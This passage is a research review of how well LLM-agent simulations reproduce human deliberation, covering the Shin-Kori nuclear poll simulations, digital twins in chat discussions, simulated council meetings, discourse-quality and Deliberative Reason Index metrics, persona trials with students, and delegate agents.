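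The simulations did better at reproducing the panel's decline in indecision. Jang and colleagues also asked the agents a version of the question with an undecided option, and the share of undecided agents fell over the course of the simulation in all six models, as it did in the panel. GPT-4.1-mini came closest, with a drop from 37% to 9%, compared with 36% to 3% in the panel. With GPT-6-luna, the share fell from 67% to zero.

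The agents were also fairly good at reproducing which groups were more favourable. In 21 comparisons where two real groups differed by more than five points, each model put the right group ahead 17 to 21 times. With the census-based personas and other policy questions, the models had done no better than chance. The most likely reason for the difference is that these profiles included party affiliation and the president had campaigned on this issue. The models' estimates of each group's support were still off by an average of 10 to 32 points, depending on the model.

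In another run, the researchers told each agent which side its real respondent had taken in the phone survey. This raised the final shares to between 43 and 54%, closer to the panel's 59%, mostly because agents adopted the side they were given. Among agents whose own answer after the summaries differed from that side, 88 to 100% ended on it. The improvement therefore came from giving the agents the survey answers, and the survey alone predicted the panel's result better than the simulation did.

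### Testing for recall of the real outcome

The Shin-Kori poll was international news, so its outcome is in the models' training data. When Jang and colleagues asked the six models about the outcome without giving them a persona, all of them correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. This is a problem for any test on past events, because a simulation can get the right result by reproducing it from the training data.

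The simulations got the wrong result in this case, so recall clearly didn't make them accurate, but it might still have affected the agents' answers. To find out, the researchers repeated the experiment with a fictional plant. They renamed Shin-Kori 5 and 6 "Garam units 1 and 2", removed the date, and replaced the names of places around the plant with descriptions such as "nearby large cities".

None of the simulations came more than two points closer to the panel. Three moved further away, and GPT-6-luna's final share fell from 45% to 19%. This suggests that knowledge of the real poll was not causing the mismatch.

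The names clearly matter, though. Before the agents read anything, support for resuming construction was 4 to 26 points lower for the fictional plant in five of the six models. Some trace of the real outcome may have raised support for Shin-Kori, or the models may associate Shin-Kori with a half-built plant and a lot of money already spent, which the agents could not have known about Garam before reading the summaries. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The models may also have recognised the case despite the changed names, since the summaries kept the construction figures, the Fukushima accident and a 2016 earthquake in the Korean city of Gyeongju.

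The fictional version was less accurate on average, but it is probably more relevant for forecasting a future deliberation, because there will be no published outcome for the model to recall.

### How much weight one poll can bear

Jang and colleagues point out that their discussion was much more limited than the real one. The agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, while the panel had a book, lectures and weeks to think. The agents also had no experts to question and no moderators. Each persona consisted of five facts, which is very little to infer someone's view of nuclear power from. A richer simulation might do better, but nobody has yet run one on this poll.

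Small details of a real event can also affect its results. In *Compensation to Local Residents*, Kim and Yim (2018) examined panel members' written answers to a final survey question about what the government should do next. Many wanted it to protect or compensate people living near the plant, although the study materials had hardly mentioned this. Kim and Yim traced the idea to a speech that the side opposed to the reactors gave just before the survey, and they suspect that participants gave too much weight to the last thing they had heard. The evidence is circumstantial, but if they are right, a simulation would need to include that speech just before the survey to reproduce those answers.

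The human panel had no control group of similar people who stayed at home, a limitation reported in the 2021 study. National television was broadcasting debates about the reactors around the same time, so some undecided participants might have made up their minds without the forum. Jang and colleagues can compare their agents' discussions with monologues, but there is no equivalent comparison for the panel. They also had participants' individual answers only from the first wave, so they could not check whether the agents that changed their minds matched the people who did.

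The largest limitation is that this comparison uses a single poll, in which the balance of opinion barely moved. Opinion has shifted much more in other polls. In 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident, the Japanese government held a deliberative poll on how much nuclear power the country should use in 2030. According to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*, support for using none rose from 32.6% to 41.1% after participants received background material, and to 46.7% after the forum. Matsui (2020), who compared the two countries' polls, also reports a significant increase in Japan. Agents that drift against nuclear power whatever they hear would have matched the direction of change in Japan but not in Korea. Researchers need many polls, with opinion moving in different directions, to distinguish a simulation that works from one whose bias happens to match the result.

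### Twins of people in real conversations

Chuang and colleagues' DEBATE recordings from the United States fill two of these gaps, because they cover 107 topics and follow each of 2,792 people individually. However, they are further from a minipublic, because participants had no briefing or facilitator and the whole session took less than half an hour. In each group of four, members each wrote a short public post, then chatted in pairs for four minutes at a time.

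Chuang and colleagues tested digital twins of the participants in three versions of these conversations, each with less human material than the one before. In the easiest version, the twin was given the real conversation so far and wrote the next message. In the middle one, the public posts were real but the chats were simulated. In the hardest, the twins started with only their participant's profile, initial opinion and first post, and generated everything else, as agents in a simulated deliberation do.

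The researchers scored each message's position on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5 and measured how far the twins' positions were from the real people's. For GPT-4o-mini, one of the better of the six models tested (all now old), the average distance was 1.13 in the easiest version, 1.25 in the middle one and 1.30 in the hardest. The distance grew as more of what the twins were responding to came from other twins.

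When the twins could see the real conversation, removing the person's profile and initial opinion made no difference to accuracy, presumably because people had already revealed their views in what they wrote. In the middle version, removing the same information increased the average distance from 1.24 to 1.34.

Chuang and colleagues measured the twins' excessive convergence in the hardest version, using topics such as whether angels are real or whether the planets influence personality. The real groups disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. The twins' posts also became more favourable to the statements under discussion, most of which were false, but their average private rating did not change. A researcher with only the transcripts would have reported a shift in opinion that the private ratings did not show.

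The evidence that the twins were too sensitive to their partners is less clear-cut. Among real people, the correlation between a change in private opinion and the initial gap between the person and their first partner was 0.41, compared with 0.53 among twins. But these correlations may overstate influence for both. If $x_i$ is a participant's opinion and $x_j$ is the partner's, the two quantities are

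$$x_i^{\text{final}} - x_i^{\text{initial}} \quad\text{and}\quad x_j^{\text{initial}} - x_i^{\text{initial}}.$$

Both subtract the participant's own initial opinion. Someone who happens to give an extreme answer at first and a more typical one later will therefore seem to have moved towards the partner, even if they ignored what the partner wrote. The twins' extreme answers also moved back towards the middle more consistently than people's did, which could explain some of the twins' apparent susceptibility.

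In preliminary experiments, training the models on the human conversations made the twins' messages more human in length and wording, but brought them no closer to what the real people meant or which side they took.

### Simulated meetings that pass for real ones

Merrill and Srivastava found larger gains from fine-tuning, but they measured different things. They used recordings of the District of Columbia's highest court, a school board in Albemarle County, Virginia, and the Waipā District Council in New Zealand. A program identified each speaker from the name shown on the Zoom screen, so that a model could learn how a particular judge or councillor talks across meetings. The transcripts contain about 1.7 million words and are tagged by the function of each turn.

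One of their measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts real text that it has not seen. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

The table compares models given only a description of each speaker with the same models after fine-tuning on tagged transcripts. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The other measures are shares between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

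| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 26.4 → 8.2 | 15.1 → 5.9 | 19.3 → 5.7 |
| A classifier accepts the turn as the target speaker's | 0.26 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.59 | 0.33 → 0.61 |
| A classifier picks the target out of all speakers | 0.16 → 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.15 → 0.33 |
| The meeting attempts a vote when it should | 0.17 → 0.47 | 0.09 → 0.30 | 0.16 → 0.30 |
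| Speakers vote in line with their comments | 0.81 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.74 | 0.31 → 0.59 |
| Speakers respond properly to questions and requests | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.83 → 0.66 | 0.47 → 0.80 |

The models clearly got better at sounding like the people in the recordings, but the gains are less impressive in other respects. Part of the drop in perplexity comes from the tags, which made the text easier to predict even for models without fine-tuning. A classifier could still identify the intended speaker only a third of the time at best. In most simulated meetings that should have reached a vote, the speakers never attempted one.

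Fine-tuning also did not reliably make speakers vote as they had argued. In the runs with tags, consistency between comments and votes was lower after fine-tuning in all three models, falling from 0.93 to 0.74 in Llama, for example. These averages cover only three institutions, and the results vary widely between them, so the drop might be due to chance. Some of the procedural improvement is also possible without fine-tuning. When Merrill and Srivastava gave the original models a timed agenda and had them note the time at each turn, Llama's vote-attempt rate rose from 0.09 to 0.59, higher than after fine-tuning.

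For the human ratings, crowdworkers compared a four-turn excerpt from a real meeting with one from a simulated meeting and chose which they thought was real. They were right 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They recognised the real excerpt 60% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B, whose speakers sounded too polished, but only 36% of the time against Llama, so they usually mistook Llama's excerpt for the real one.

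This test can't show whether a simulation predicts what a body would decide. Four turns rarely contain a decision, and the raters did not know how the real meeting ended. Suppose a school board approves a new bus contract by four votes to three. A simulation in which the same members reject it by four to three could be just as realistic in every line, and a rater could not tell that the outcome was wrong. Conversely, a one-line forecast of approval would be correct, but no rater would mistake it for a real transcript. The measure of vote attempts also covers only whether a vote takes place, not its result.

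Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that such simulations need "stronger decision-level validation". Researchers could test them on meetings held after the models' training data ends, give the agents only the papers members had beforehand, simulate each meeting many times, and compare the results with the recorded votes. The simulation would also have to predict outcomes more accurately than simple rules, such as assuming that every motion passes or that each member votes as they did the last time a similar question came up.

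## Measuring the reasoning and diversity of simulated groups

How realistic a simulated meeting sounds does not show how well its members reasoned together. Researchers who study real minipublics measure reasoning by scoring transcripts of what participants say or by comparing participants' survey answers before and after the discussion. Simulated groups match people on the transcript scores but fall short on the survey measure. Some of the shortfall may come from how researchers set up the agents.

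### Scoring what participants say

Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues introduced the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003). They based it on Habermas's discourse ethics, his account of the rules of fair argument. A coder scores each contribution on qualities such as justification, respect for others and concern for the common good. In the version that Jang and colleagues used, a demand to close the main street scores 0 for justification if it comes with no reason, 1 with an incomplete reason, 2 with a complete reason linked to the demand, and 3 with several reasons or a sophisticated one.

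AQuA, which Behrendt and colleagues published in 2024, automates the coding with a set of small models trained on human coders' decisions. Flechtner used it to score 1,320 discussions among groups of five agents. The discussions averaged 2.94 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.98 for Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and it would be too small to matter even if it were significant. The agents' scores also varied much less than the human ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 compared with 0.43. Averaging may explain part of that gap, since each simulated score covers a whole discussion, and there are almost certainly too many human scores (910) for each to cover a whole discussion from a single poll.

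A discussion can score well on the DQI even if the agents don't listen to one another. Jang and colleagues had two judge models, Claude-Opus-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-pro, apply the DQI to three kinds of GPT-6-sol transcript: ordinary discussions, in which 47% of the agents changed sides; discussions in which a reminder or an opening speech kept every agent on its starting side; and monologues written in isolation.

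| Measure | Ordinary discussion | Nobody changes sides | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification (0–3) | 1.94 | 1.98 | 2.15 |
| Common good (0–2) | 1.31 | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| Respect (0–2) | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.28 |
| Reciprocity (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.96 | – |
| Agents giving reasons for both sides | 61% | 86% | – |

(The monologue scores come from a larger set of rooms, whose discussions scored 1.95, 1.34 and 1.25 on the first three measures.)

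The monologues scored highest on justification even though the speakers had nobody to convince. The groups in which nobody changed sides scored much higher on respect, perhaps because a turn receives the top score for acknowledging counterarguments, and an agent with a side to defend has more reason to mention them. A researcher who chose the best discussion by its scores could easily choose one in which no argument had any effect.

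The scores are also not very reliable, especially for justification. Weighted kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two judge models had a kappa of 0.66 on respect but only 0.27 on justification. Two of the researchers scored 105 turns by hand and agreed even less on justification, at 0.19. GPT-6-sol gave its own discussions 2.75 for justification, while the other two models gave them 1.95.

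A simpler count is more encouraging for surfacing arguments. Each agent gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in its first turn and 4.1 over all three turns, but nobody compared those reasons with the ones real Koreans would give.

### The Deliberative Reason Index

Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, proposed judging a deliberation by what it produces. One of their standards is meta-consensus. People who have deliberated well may still disagree about what to do, but they should share an understanding of which considerations matter and what follows from them. For example, two residents' rankings of the plans for the main street should be about as similar as their views on fumes, deliveries and parking.

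The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures this consistency. Participants rate about 20 to 40 statements taken from the public debate, called considerations, and rank a handful of policies, called preferences. They do so before and after deliberating. Niemeyer and Veri, in the 2022 chapter *Deliberative reason index*, calculate the index from every possible pair of participants:

1. Correlate the two people's ratings of the considerations, which gives $\rho^{\text{cons}}$, and their rankings of the policies, which gives $\rho^{\text{pref}}$. They use Spearman correlations, which are 1 if both people put the items in the same order and −1 if their orders are exactly opposite.
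2. Calculate the pair's inconsistency, $d = |\rho^{\text{pref}} - \rho^{\text{cons}}| / \sqrt{2}$. This is the distance of the pair from the diagonal line on a graph where the two correlations are equal.
3. Average $d$ over all pairs to get $\bar{D}$, and convert it into the index:

$$\text{DRI} = \frac{\lambda - 2\bar{D}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the largest average distance the group could have. A group with no inconsistency scores 1, and a group with half the maximum scores 0.

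Suppose a shopkeeper, a pensioner and a student discuss policies for the main street. None of them changes their view of the considerations, but the pensioner, who shares most of the shopkeeper's concerns, changes her ranking of the policies.

| Pair | Considerations | Preferences before | Preferences after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper and pensioner | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
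| Shopkeeper and student | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pensioner and student | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Before the discussion, the average gap between the two correlations is 0.3, so $\bar{D}$ is 0.3/√2, or 0.21. Niemeyer and Veri give $\lambda$ as 0.47 for three people, which makes the DRI (0.47 − 0.42)/0.47, or about 0.1. Afterwards, the average gap is 0.1 and the DRI is about 0.7. The pensioner and the student disagree more than before, but the index rises because their disagreement over policy matches their disagreement over the reasons.

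For large groups, Niemeyer and Veri set $\lambda$ to √2/2, or about 0.71, which simplifies the formula to 1 minus twice the average gap. Flechtner prints this simpler formula and says it runs from −1 to 1. However, two people who agree perfectly on the considerations but rank the policies in opposite orders have a gap of 2, which gives −3. Niemeyer and Veri's own values for $\lambda$ come from an example in which no gap exceeds 1, so their index stays above −1 only if $\lambda$ is the largest average the group could reach. Most real groups score above 0, so the lower limit seldom matters, but the constant also affects the size of a gain. With 0.71 instead of 0.47, the DRI in the example would go from 0.4 to 0.8. The software package *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) offers both an "original" and an "adjusted" formula, so researchers need to say which one they used.

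In human groups, the index usually rises after deliberation. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase in 16 of 19 forums, with an average effect of 0.113. The most dramatic case was a citizens' jury on a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland, where the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. The jurors had agreed from the start that the rainforest and the reef deserved protection, but campaigns built on a few misleading claims had divided them over the road. After deliberating, they had changed their views of the considerations only slightly but their preferences a lot, and a strong majority wanted to close the road.

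Such gains might have causes other than reasoning. In a Swedish study, a control group answered the survey twice without deliberating, and its DRI did not improve. Niemeyer and colleagues also consider conformity. If people conformed only on the policy, their preferences would become more alike while their considerations still differed, which would lower the index. They acknowledge that conformity on both would raise it, but think this unlikely because people answer in private and gain nothing by pretending. This argument doesn't apply to agents, whose survey answers can follow from whatever text is in the prompt.

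### The benchmark with 1,980 runs

Flechtner gave the five-agent groups the DRI surveys from 12 real citizens' assemblies, on subjects such as climate policy, healthcare and bioethics. The 11 model configurations used five model families from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and two configurations mixed families within a group. Some groups answered the survey twice without a discussion, some were only asked to deliberate, and others were also given a list of norms, such as giving reasons and not rushing to consensus. Flechtner ran every combination of survey, configuration and condition five times, for a total of 1,980 runs. *Can LLMs deliberate?* presents the same results and releases the simulation software, DelibSim.

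To measure diversity, Flechtner put each participant's standardised survey answers into a list of numbers, $x_i$, and averaged the distance between every two participants:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert.$$

The units have no meaning of their own, so only comparisons are informative. The human figures for the DRI and diversity come from 407 people in the same 12 assemblies.

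| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality (AQuA) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.3 to +0.4 | −1.2 |

The DRI gain in the table is for groups that were given the list of norms. Groups without the list had a smaller gain that was not reliably different from zero. Even for groups with the list, the evidence is weak, because the confidence interval that accounts for the choice of topics runs from −0.004 to 0.076, which includes zero.

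The effect also varied widely around the average, depending on the topic. On what to do about an old bridge in Fremantle, Australia, it was about 0.24, more than people usually achieve. On Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala, it was negative. Flechtner concludes that agents cope with practical questions and fail on contested values. This explanation is plausible, but Flechtner proposed it after seeing the results. The bridge is also an odd example of a question that involves few values, because under one of the outlooks that Flechtner derived from the Fremantle participants, replacing the bridge is cultural erasure.

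The small gain is hard to interpret, partly because a group that starts out very similar may have little room to improve. Five agents that give identical answers have a DRI of 1 before they deliberate. A permutation test in Kreia Umbelino and Veri's software could help by checking how often an equally high DRI would arise if considerations and preferences were matched at random. In a group of nearly identical agents, swapping one agent's preferences for another's would hardly change the score.

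The second survey also showed each agent its own earlier answers and asked it to update them. This may have reduced the gain, since agents tend to stick to a position that appears in their prompt. Flechtner's comparison group answered the survey without speaking, and there was no sealed monologue condition, so even the 0.03 gain might come from the agents' own speeches rather than from anything they heard.

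### The same model or the same instructions?

Low diversity is the most striking result in the benchmark. Flechtner attributes it to the models, which learned from overlapping text and so share values and ways of framing an issue. But the setup also limited diversity, because the agents had no personas. Except in the mixed groups, all five agents were the same model answering the same survey prompt at temperature 0, so the differences between them before the discussion were mostly random. Groups that mixed model families started with a diversity of about 9.5, roughly half the human level.

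The agents' rise in diversity during discussion is also less remarkable than it sounds, because they started so close together that they could hardly have converged much further and almost any change would push them apart. Both groups' changes were small in relative terms, with human diversity falling by about 6% and the agents' rising by 4 to 6%.

Flechtner recognised the problem with identical instructions and ran a pilot with personas, using two models and 60 discussions on three topics. For each topic, an algorithm sorted the real participants into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations before deliberating. A language model then wrote a value profile for each cluster from the five statements on which it differed most from the average. A second model had to recover at least three of the five statements from the profile alone, which took about six attempts per cluster. Each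 simulated group had one agent per profile.

Changing the instructions raised the simulated groups' starting diversity from 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human groups' 18.8. The sameness in the main runs therefore came largely from the original instructions, and researchers can remove it.

The simulated groups overshoot the human level because of how they were put together. On Australian energy policy, the five clusters contained 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 participants, and each cluster got one agent. Three of the five agents therefore represented outlooks that only 5 of the 29 participants held. The profiles also leave out whatever a cluster had in common with everyone else, and that common ground is often a large part of what lets people agree.

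More diversity did not lead to better reasoning as measured by the DRI. The table compares the changes in the simulated groups during discussion with those in human assemblies.

| Change in | Agents with personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| DRI | −0.058 | +0.099 |
| Agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Agreement on preferences | −0.008 | +0.104 |

The agents' drop in DRI is statistically indistinguishable from zero, as is their change in agreement on preferences. They moved about as far as people did on considerations, but did not show the movement on preferences that people did. These figures don't quite support Flechtner's description of the result as a reversal, in which people adjust their preferences to their considerations and agents adjust their considerations to their preferences. If the agents had done this, their DRI should have gone up.

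The prompt may explain why. Each agent had instructions to "adopt this viewpoint consistently" in its survey answers as well as its speeches, and saw its earlier answers again in the final survey. An agent that kept its ranking of the policies was therefore following instructions. Its ratings could still rise or fall by a point, but its ranking would change only if one policy overtook another. With 60 discussions on three topics, the pilot can't separate this explanation from a real inability to reason across differences. Flechtner calls the pilot diagnostic rather than confirmatory. A repeat that gave agents the same profiles, allowed them to change their minds and hid their earlier answers would be a much better test.

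In another experiment, agents with varied starting positions converged more than people did. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule, and replaced each participant with an agent that held the same initial answer. After adjusting for differences in how people and agents took part and gave final answers, Shao found that the agent groups still reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points, and that their consensus did not indicate that their answer was correct.

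About a fifth of the human participants never posted anything, while the agents almost always did. The share of human groups counted as reaching consensus ranged from 24 to 57%, depending on how Shao scored people who stayed silent or never confirmed a final answer.

The two experiments don't contradict each other, because logic puzzles have correct answers, unlike policy questions. How far agents converge depends on what they are told about their starting position, how alike they are at the start and which answers the researcher compares, so Flechtner's benchmark doesn't show that agents generally diverge.

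### Single models against deliberating citizens

Flechtner also draws on a 2025 study in which Kreia Umbelino and Veri gave DRI surveys to 54 models, one at a time, and compared their answers with those of 526 people who had deliberated on the same issues. The average DRI was 0.18 for the models and 0.34 for the people, who did better in 19 of 24 cases. Newer models and models with extended reasoning had no clear advantage.

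The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the people had spent days hearing experts and one another, while the models had only the survey. Deliberation raises the human DRI by about 0.1, so it may explain a good part of the difference. The average also hides variation among the models. People consistently scored higher than only 23 of the 54 models and about the same as the other 31. The study avoids the problem of near-identical agents by comparing each model with real participants. Its results suggest that many models connect reasons to policies differently from the citizens they might represent, which matters most for anyone who wants an agent to speak for an absent group.

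### What the index takes for granted

Using the DRI means treating a particular way of reasoning as the right one. A wheelchair user might agree with her neighbours on 29 of 30 statements about the main street, differ only on whether the new paving would be passable, and for that reason rank the policies in the opposite order. Her correlation with them would be high on considerations and −1 on preferences, so she would score as highly inconsistent, although most people would call her position sensible. Niemeyer and colleagues could reply that good deliberation would lead the whole group to take her concern into account, which would move the others' rankings towards hers. Until that happened, though, the group would score lower because she had one decisive reason.

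Flechtner also acknowledges that the index can't measure power, recognition or forms of communication other than argument, and that it records only a pattern in survey answers, which a model could produce without any reasoning. Flechtner therefore uses discourse quality, the DRI and diversity as necessary but not sufficient conditions for deliberation, since a system that passes on all three might still be imitating it. Concluding from a failure on one of them that a group of agents doesn't deliberate is sound for the group as built and prompted, but a failure is weaker evidence of what the same models could do with better prompts or with training for the purpose.

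Adding topics is harder than changing a prompt. Twelve topics are few for a general claim about contested questions, however many times each simulation runs, and the human evidence is almost entirely Western. According to *How Deliberation Happens*, DRI scores are strictly comparable only between groups that answered the same survey. Flechtner's comparison meets that condition, but extending it to any new topic would require a separate survey and a real deliberation to set the human standard.

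Writing such a survey takes a long time because someone has to collect the arguments in circulation and reduce them to a few dozen statements. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, proposes using language models for most of this work, which would make it practical to cover many more topics. But if the same kind of model drafts the statements and plays the citizens, a reason that occurs only to real residents could be missing from both the survey and the discussion. The survey would then not reveal that the simulation had missed a reason, which is the most important failure to detect when the goal is to surface arguments.

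## Trials with human participants

A model can miss a reason that any resident would think of, but a resident who reads the transcript may notice the omission. Several research groups have tested simulated citizens with real people. In some trials, personas joined a human discussion or helped officials plan an event. In others, each agent represented a real person who had told it their views.

### Personas for people who aren't in the room

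Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried out personas at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how their university could meet its climate goals. The students signed up themselves instead of being chosen by civic lottery, and they already cared about sustainability. No university staff or local residents took part. Participants at an earlier student assembly had struggled to role-play such absent people convincingly, so Fulay and Roy had GPT-4o play them instead.

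In a one-hour trial, four small groups of students drafted questions for a panel of experts. For the first half hour, software transcribed their conversation. The model then wrote profiles of three people whose perspectives were missing, often including a local business owner or a member of the university's facilities staff. The students chose a persona and read where it disagreed with them and what it thought they had overlooked. They could also ask the model to write a question for the panel from that persona's point of view.

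The students agreed strongly that the tool had sparked discussion of missing perspectives (an average of 6.16, apparently out of 7) and found it useful (5.61). At least two groups sent the panel questions about the cost to small businesses that were clearly adapted from a question by one of the personas. But the students rejected most of the personas' questions, and some complained that they were too general or repeated what was already on the list. The prompt's instruction to keep the questions "relatively general" may be part of the reason.

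The students' self-rated empathy towards people with other views on sustainability rose from 5.47 before the assembly to 6.11 after the session. Fulay and Roy don't credit the tool with this rise, because the students had been talking to one another all day and there was no control group.

Fulay and Roy also acknowledge that they didn't ask any business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them well. Checking with the facilities staff would have been easy, since they worked on the same campus. The students could only judge whether a persona was plausible, and language models are best at producing plausible text. A later abstract of *The Empty Chair* reports that participants and facilitators doubted whether models can portray different groups accurately, especially underrepresented ones. One student feared that the tool would become a poor substitute for inviting a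 wider range of people, and suggested that it list the missing points without inventing a person to make them. Other students liked the life stories because they made the problems feel real.

In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues sorted the responses of more than 12,000 participants in a Dutch climate consultation into clusters, and a model summarised each cluster as a persona with its own background, motives and arguments. Sixteen master's students then discussed two policies in online groups of four. One policy would require homeowners to make their buildings more energy-efficient, and the other would expand wind power in the North Sea.

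Each group held two 15-minute discussions, each about a different policy. Both discussions paused five times for a message from an AI. In one, the AI introduced a missing persona and raised objections from its perspective, using evidence from a prepared collection of documents. In the other, the AI used the same documents to summarise the discussion, point out common ground and suggest a compromise.

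Xia and colleagues wanted to know whether the personas would reduce group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to move further in the direction they already lean. With the common-ground AI, two of the four groups moved further in their original direction. With the persona AI, most groups became more moderate. Fewer individuals moved in the direction their group had been leaning, mainly because more stayed where they were.

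Four groups are far too few to settle the question, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. No group talked without an AI, so it isn't clear whether the common-ground messages pushed groups towards extremes or just didn't prevent the shift. Moderation also isn't always an improvement. A group that becomes surer of its view after hearing good arguments would count as polarized on this measure.

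The personas may not have mattered much. Participants rated the persona AI higher than the common-ground AI for balancing the arguments (5.17 against 3.98), but the difference was smaller for reducing the social pressure to agree (4.50 against 3.86). They also reported no more respect or empathy for other opinions. The same objections might have worked as well without a fictional person attached, as the student at the sustainability assembly had suggested, but nobody has yet compared objections with and without personas.

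Xia and colleagues report no check by people from the missing groups. Their use of survey answers improves on pure invention, because real people made the personas' main arguments. But the model still decides whose perspective is missing and has to guess how such a person would respond to what the students have just said. It is also unclear how much such personas change what people go on to say. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) recommends testing this by bringing agents with underrepresented perspectives into human discussions.

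### The families missing from the stadium

Officials have used a simulation for longer, and with more practical consequences, in emergency planning. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, worked for 16 months with five members of a university's emergency preparedness team. Their agents receive announcements, message one another and decide where to go, while a conventional program controls how they walk. The agents don't deliberate about policy, but the project is relevant to simulated deliberation because it shows what makes officials trust simulated people and how that trust can go wrong.

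The first version had 100 agents react to a lockdown announcement and pass on rumours. The planners thought misinformation was an important problem but doubted the simulation would be useful. Much of the communication in a real emergency happens in private channels, so they couldn't check the simulation against it. Li and colleagues therefore switched to simulating an evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, which everyone could go and watch.

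When the planners saw a version with 500 agents, they listed what was missing, including the aisles, people with limited mobility and the volunteers who direct the crowd. Li and colleagues consider such mistakes useful because they prompt experts to mention things they know but hadn't thought to say. By April 2025, the simulation had 3,000 agents and a realistic stadium, and the planners were confident enough to use recordings of it to train volunteers for the ceremony in May.

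At the ceremony, Li and colleagues saw that more than half of the people in the stadium were the students' families and friends. The worst congestion formed near the family seats, where students went to find their relatives. The simulation had treated every attendee as a student acting alone, but the planners had reviewed it twice, found it credible and trained volunteers with it.

Li and colleagues then added the families, which brought the total to about 13,000 agents. Three of the planners judged that the simulated crowd now left the stadium much as the real one had, and they used the simulation to compare plans for severe weather and bomb threats. In the severe-weather scenario, opening one more exit cut by 23% the time needed to evacuate 80% of the agents, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The planners changed their volunteer training and adopted different procedures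 for different kinds of emergency, and the proposal for an extra exit went to a feasibility review.

The planners' decisions show that they found the simulation useful, but not that the 23% figure is right, because the real crowd left in good weather with no reason to hurry. Li and colleagues also don't report having families review how the simulated families behaved. Still, the real families' attendance showed where the simulation was wrong, whereas no business owners attended the student assembly to provide a similar check.

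### What counts as a good delegate

A delegate agent speaks for a specific person who can be asked whether it represented her accurately, unlike a persona such as "a small business owner". In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) developed the standard that judges a delegate by whether the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person. The agent doesn't have to use the person's words, because many differences in wording don't affect the decision. Matching each reply separately wouldn't be enough, since small errors can add up over a discussion.

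In simplified form, their measure is

$$\text{gap} = \max_{\tau,\,Q} \; \mathcal{L}\big(E[Q(\omega) \mid \text{person takes part}],\; E[Q(\omega) \mid \text{agent takes part}]\big),$$

where $\omega$ is the outcome, $\tau$ is the decision procedure, $Q$ is how much participants value an outcome, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between two such values. Suppose a pensioner would give her town's final statement on the main street 7 out of 10 if she took part herself, and 6.5 if her agent did. The gap for that procedure is 0.5. The maximum means that an agent must do well under every procedure in the set under consideration, such as a vote as well as a negotiated statement.

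To see whether they could train such agents, Jarrett and colleagues used data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, a mediator model drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The agents wrote only the criticisms, and each could first read the opinion of the person it represented, which is a large advantage.

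Agents fine-tuned on other participants' criticisms led to final statements about as valuable to the participants as the originals. Agents without fine-tuning led to clearly worse ones. But the values were another model's estimates of how much a person would agree with a statement, and Jarrett and colleagues say future work needs human validation. They also tested only one mediator, so the agents might still do badly under other procedures.

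This mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so replacing one person with an agent changed the final statement little, even if the agent was poor. For example, one participant warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger of the two fine-tuned agents repeated this warning, but the smaller one wrote only that it agreed with the draft and thought the draft captured the nuances well. If the mediator would have ignored the warning anyway, an agent that omits it can still pass an outcome test. Such a test is therefore least likely to detect a bad delegate for people with unusual objections, who have the most to lose from one.

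### Predicting Brazilians' choices

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, measured accuracy more directly by comparing predictions with people's actual choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a public website had chosen between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices covering 67 proposals. Gudiño and colleagues fine-tuned six models on data from half the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half.

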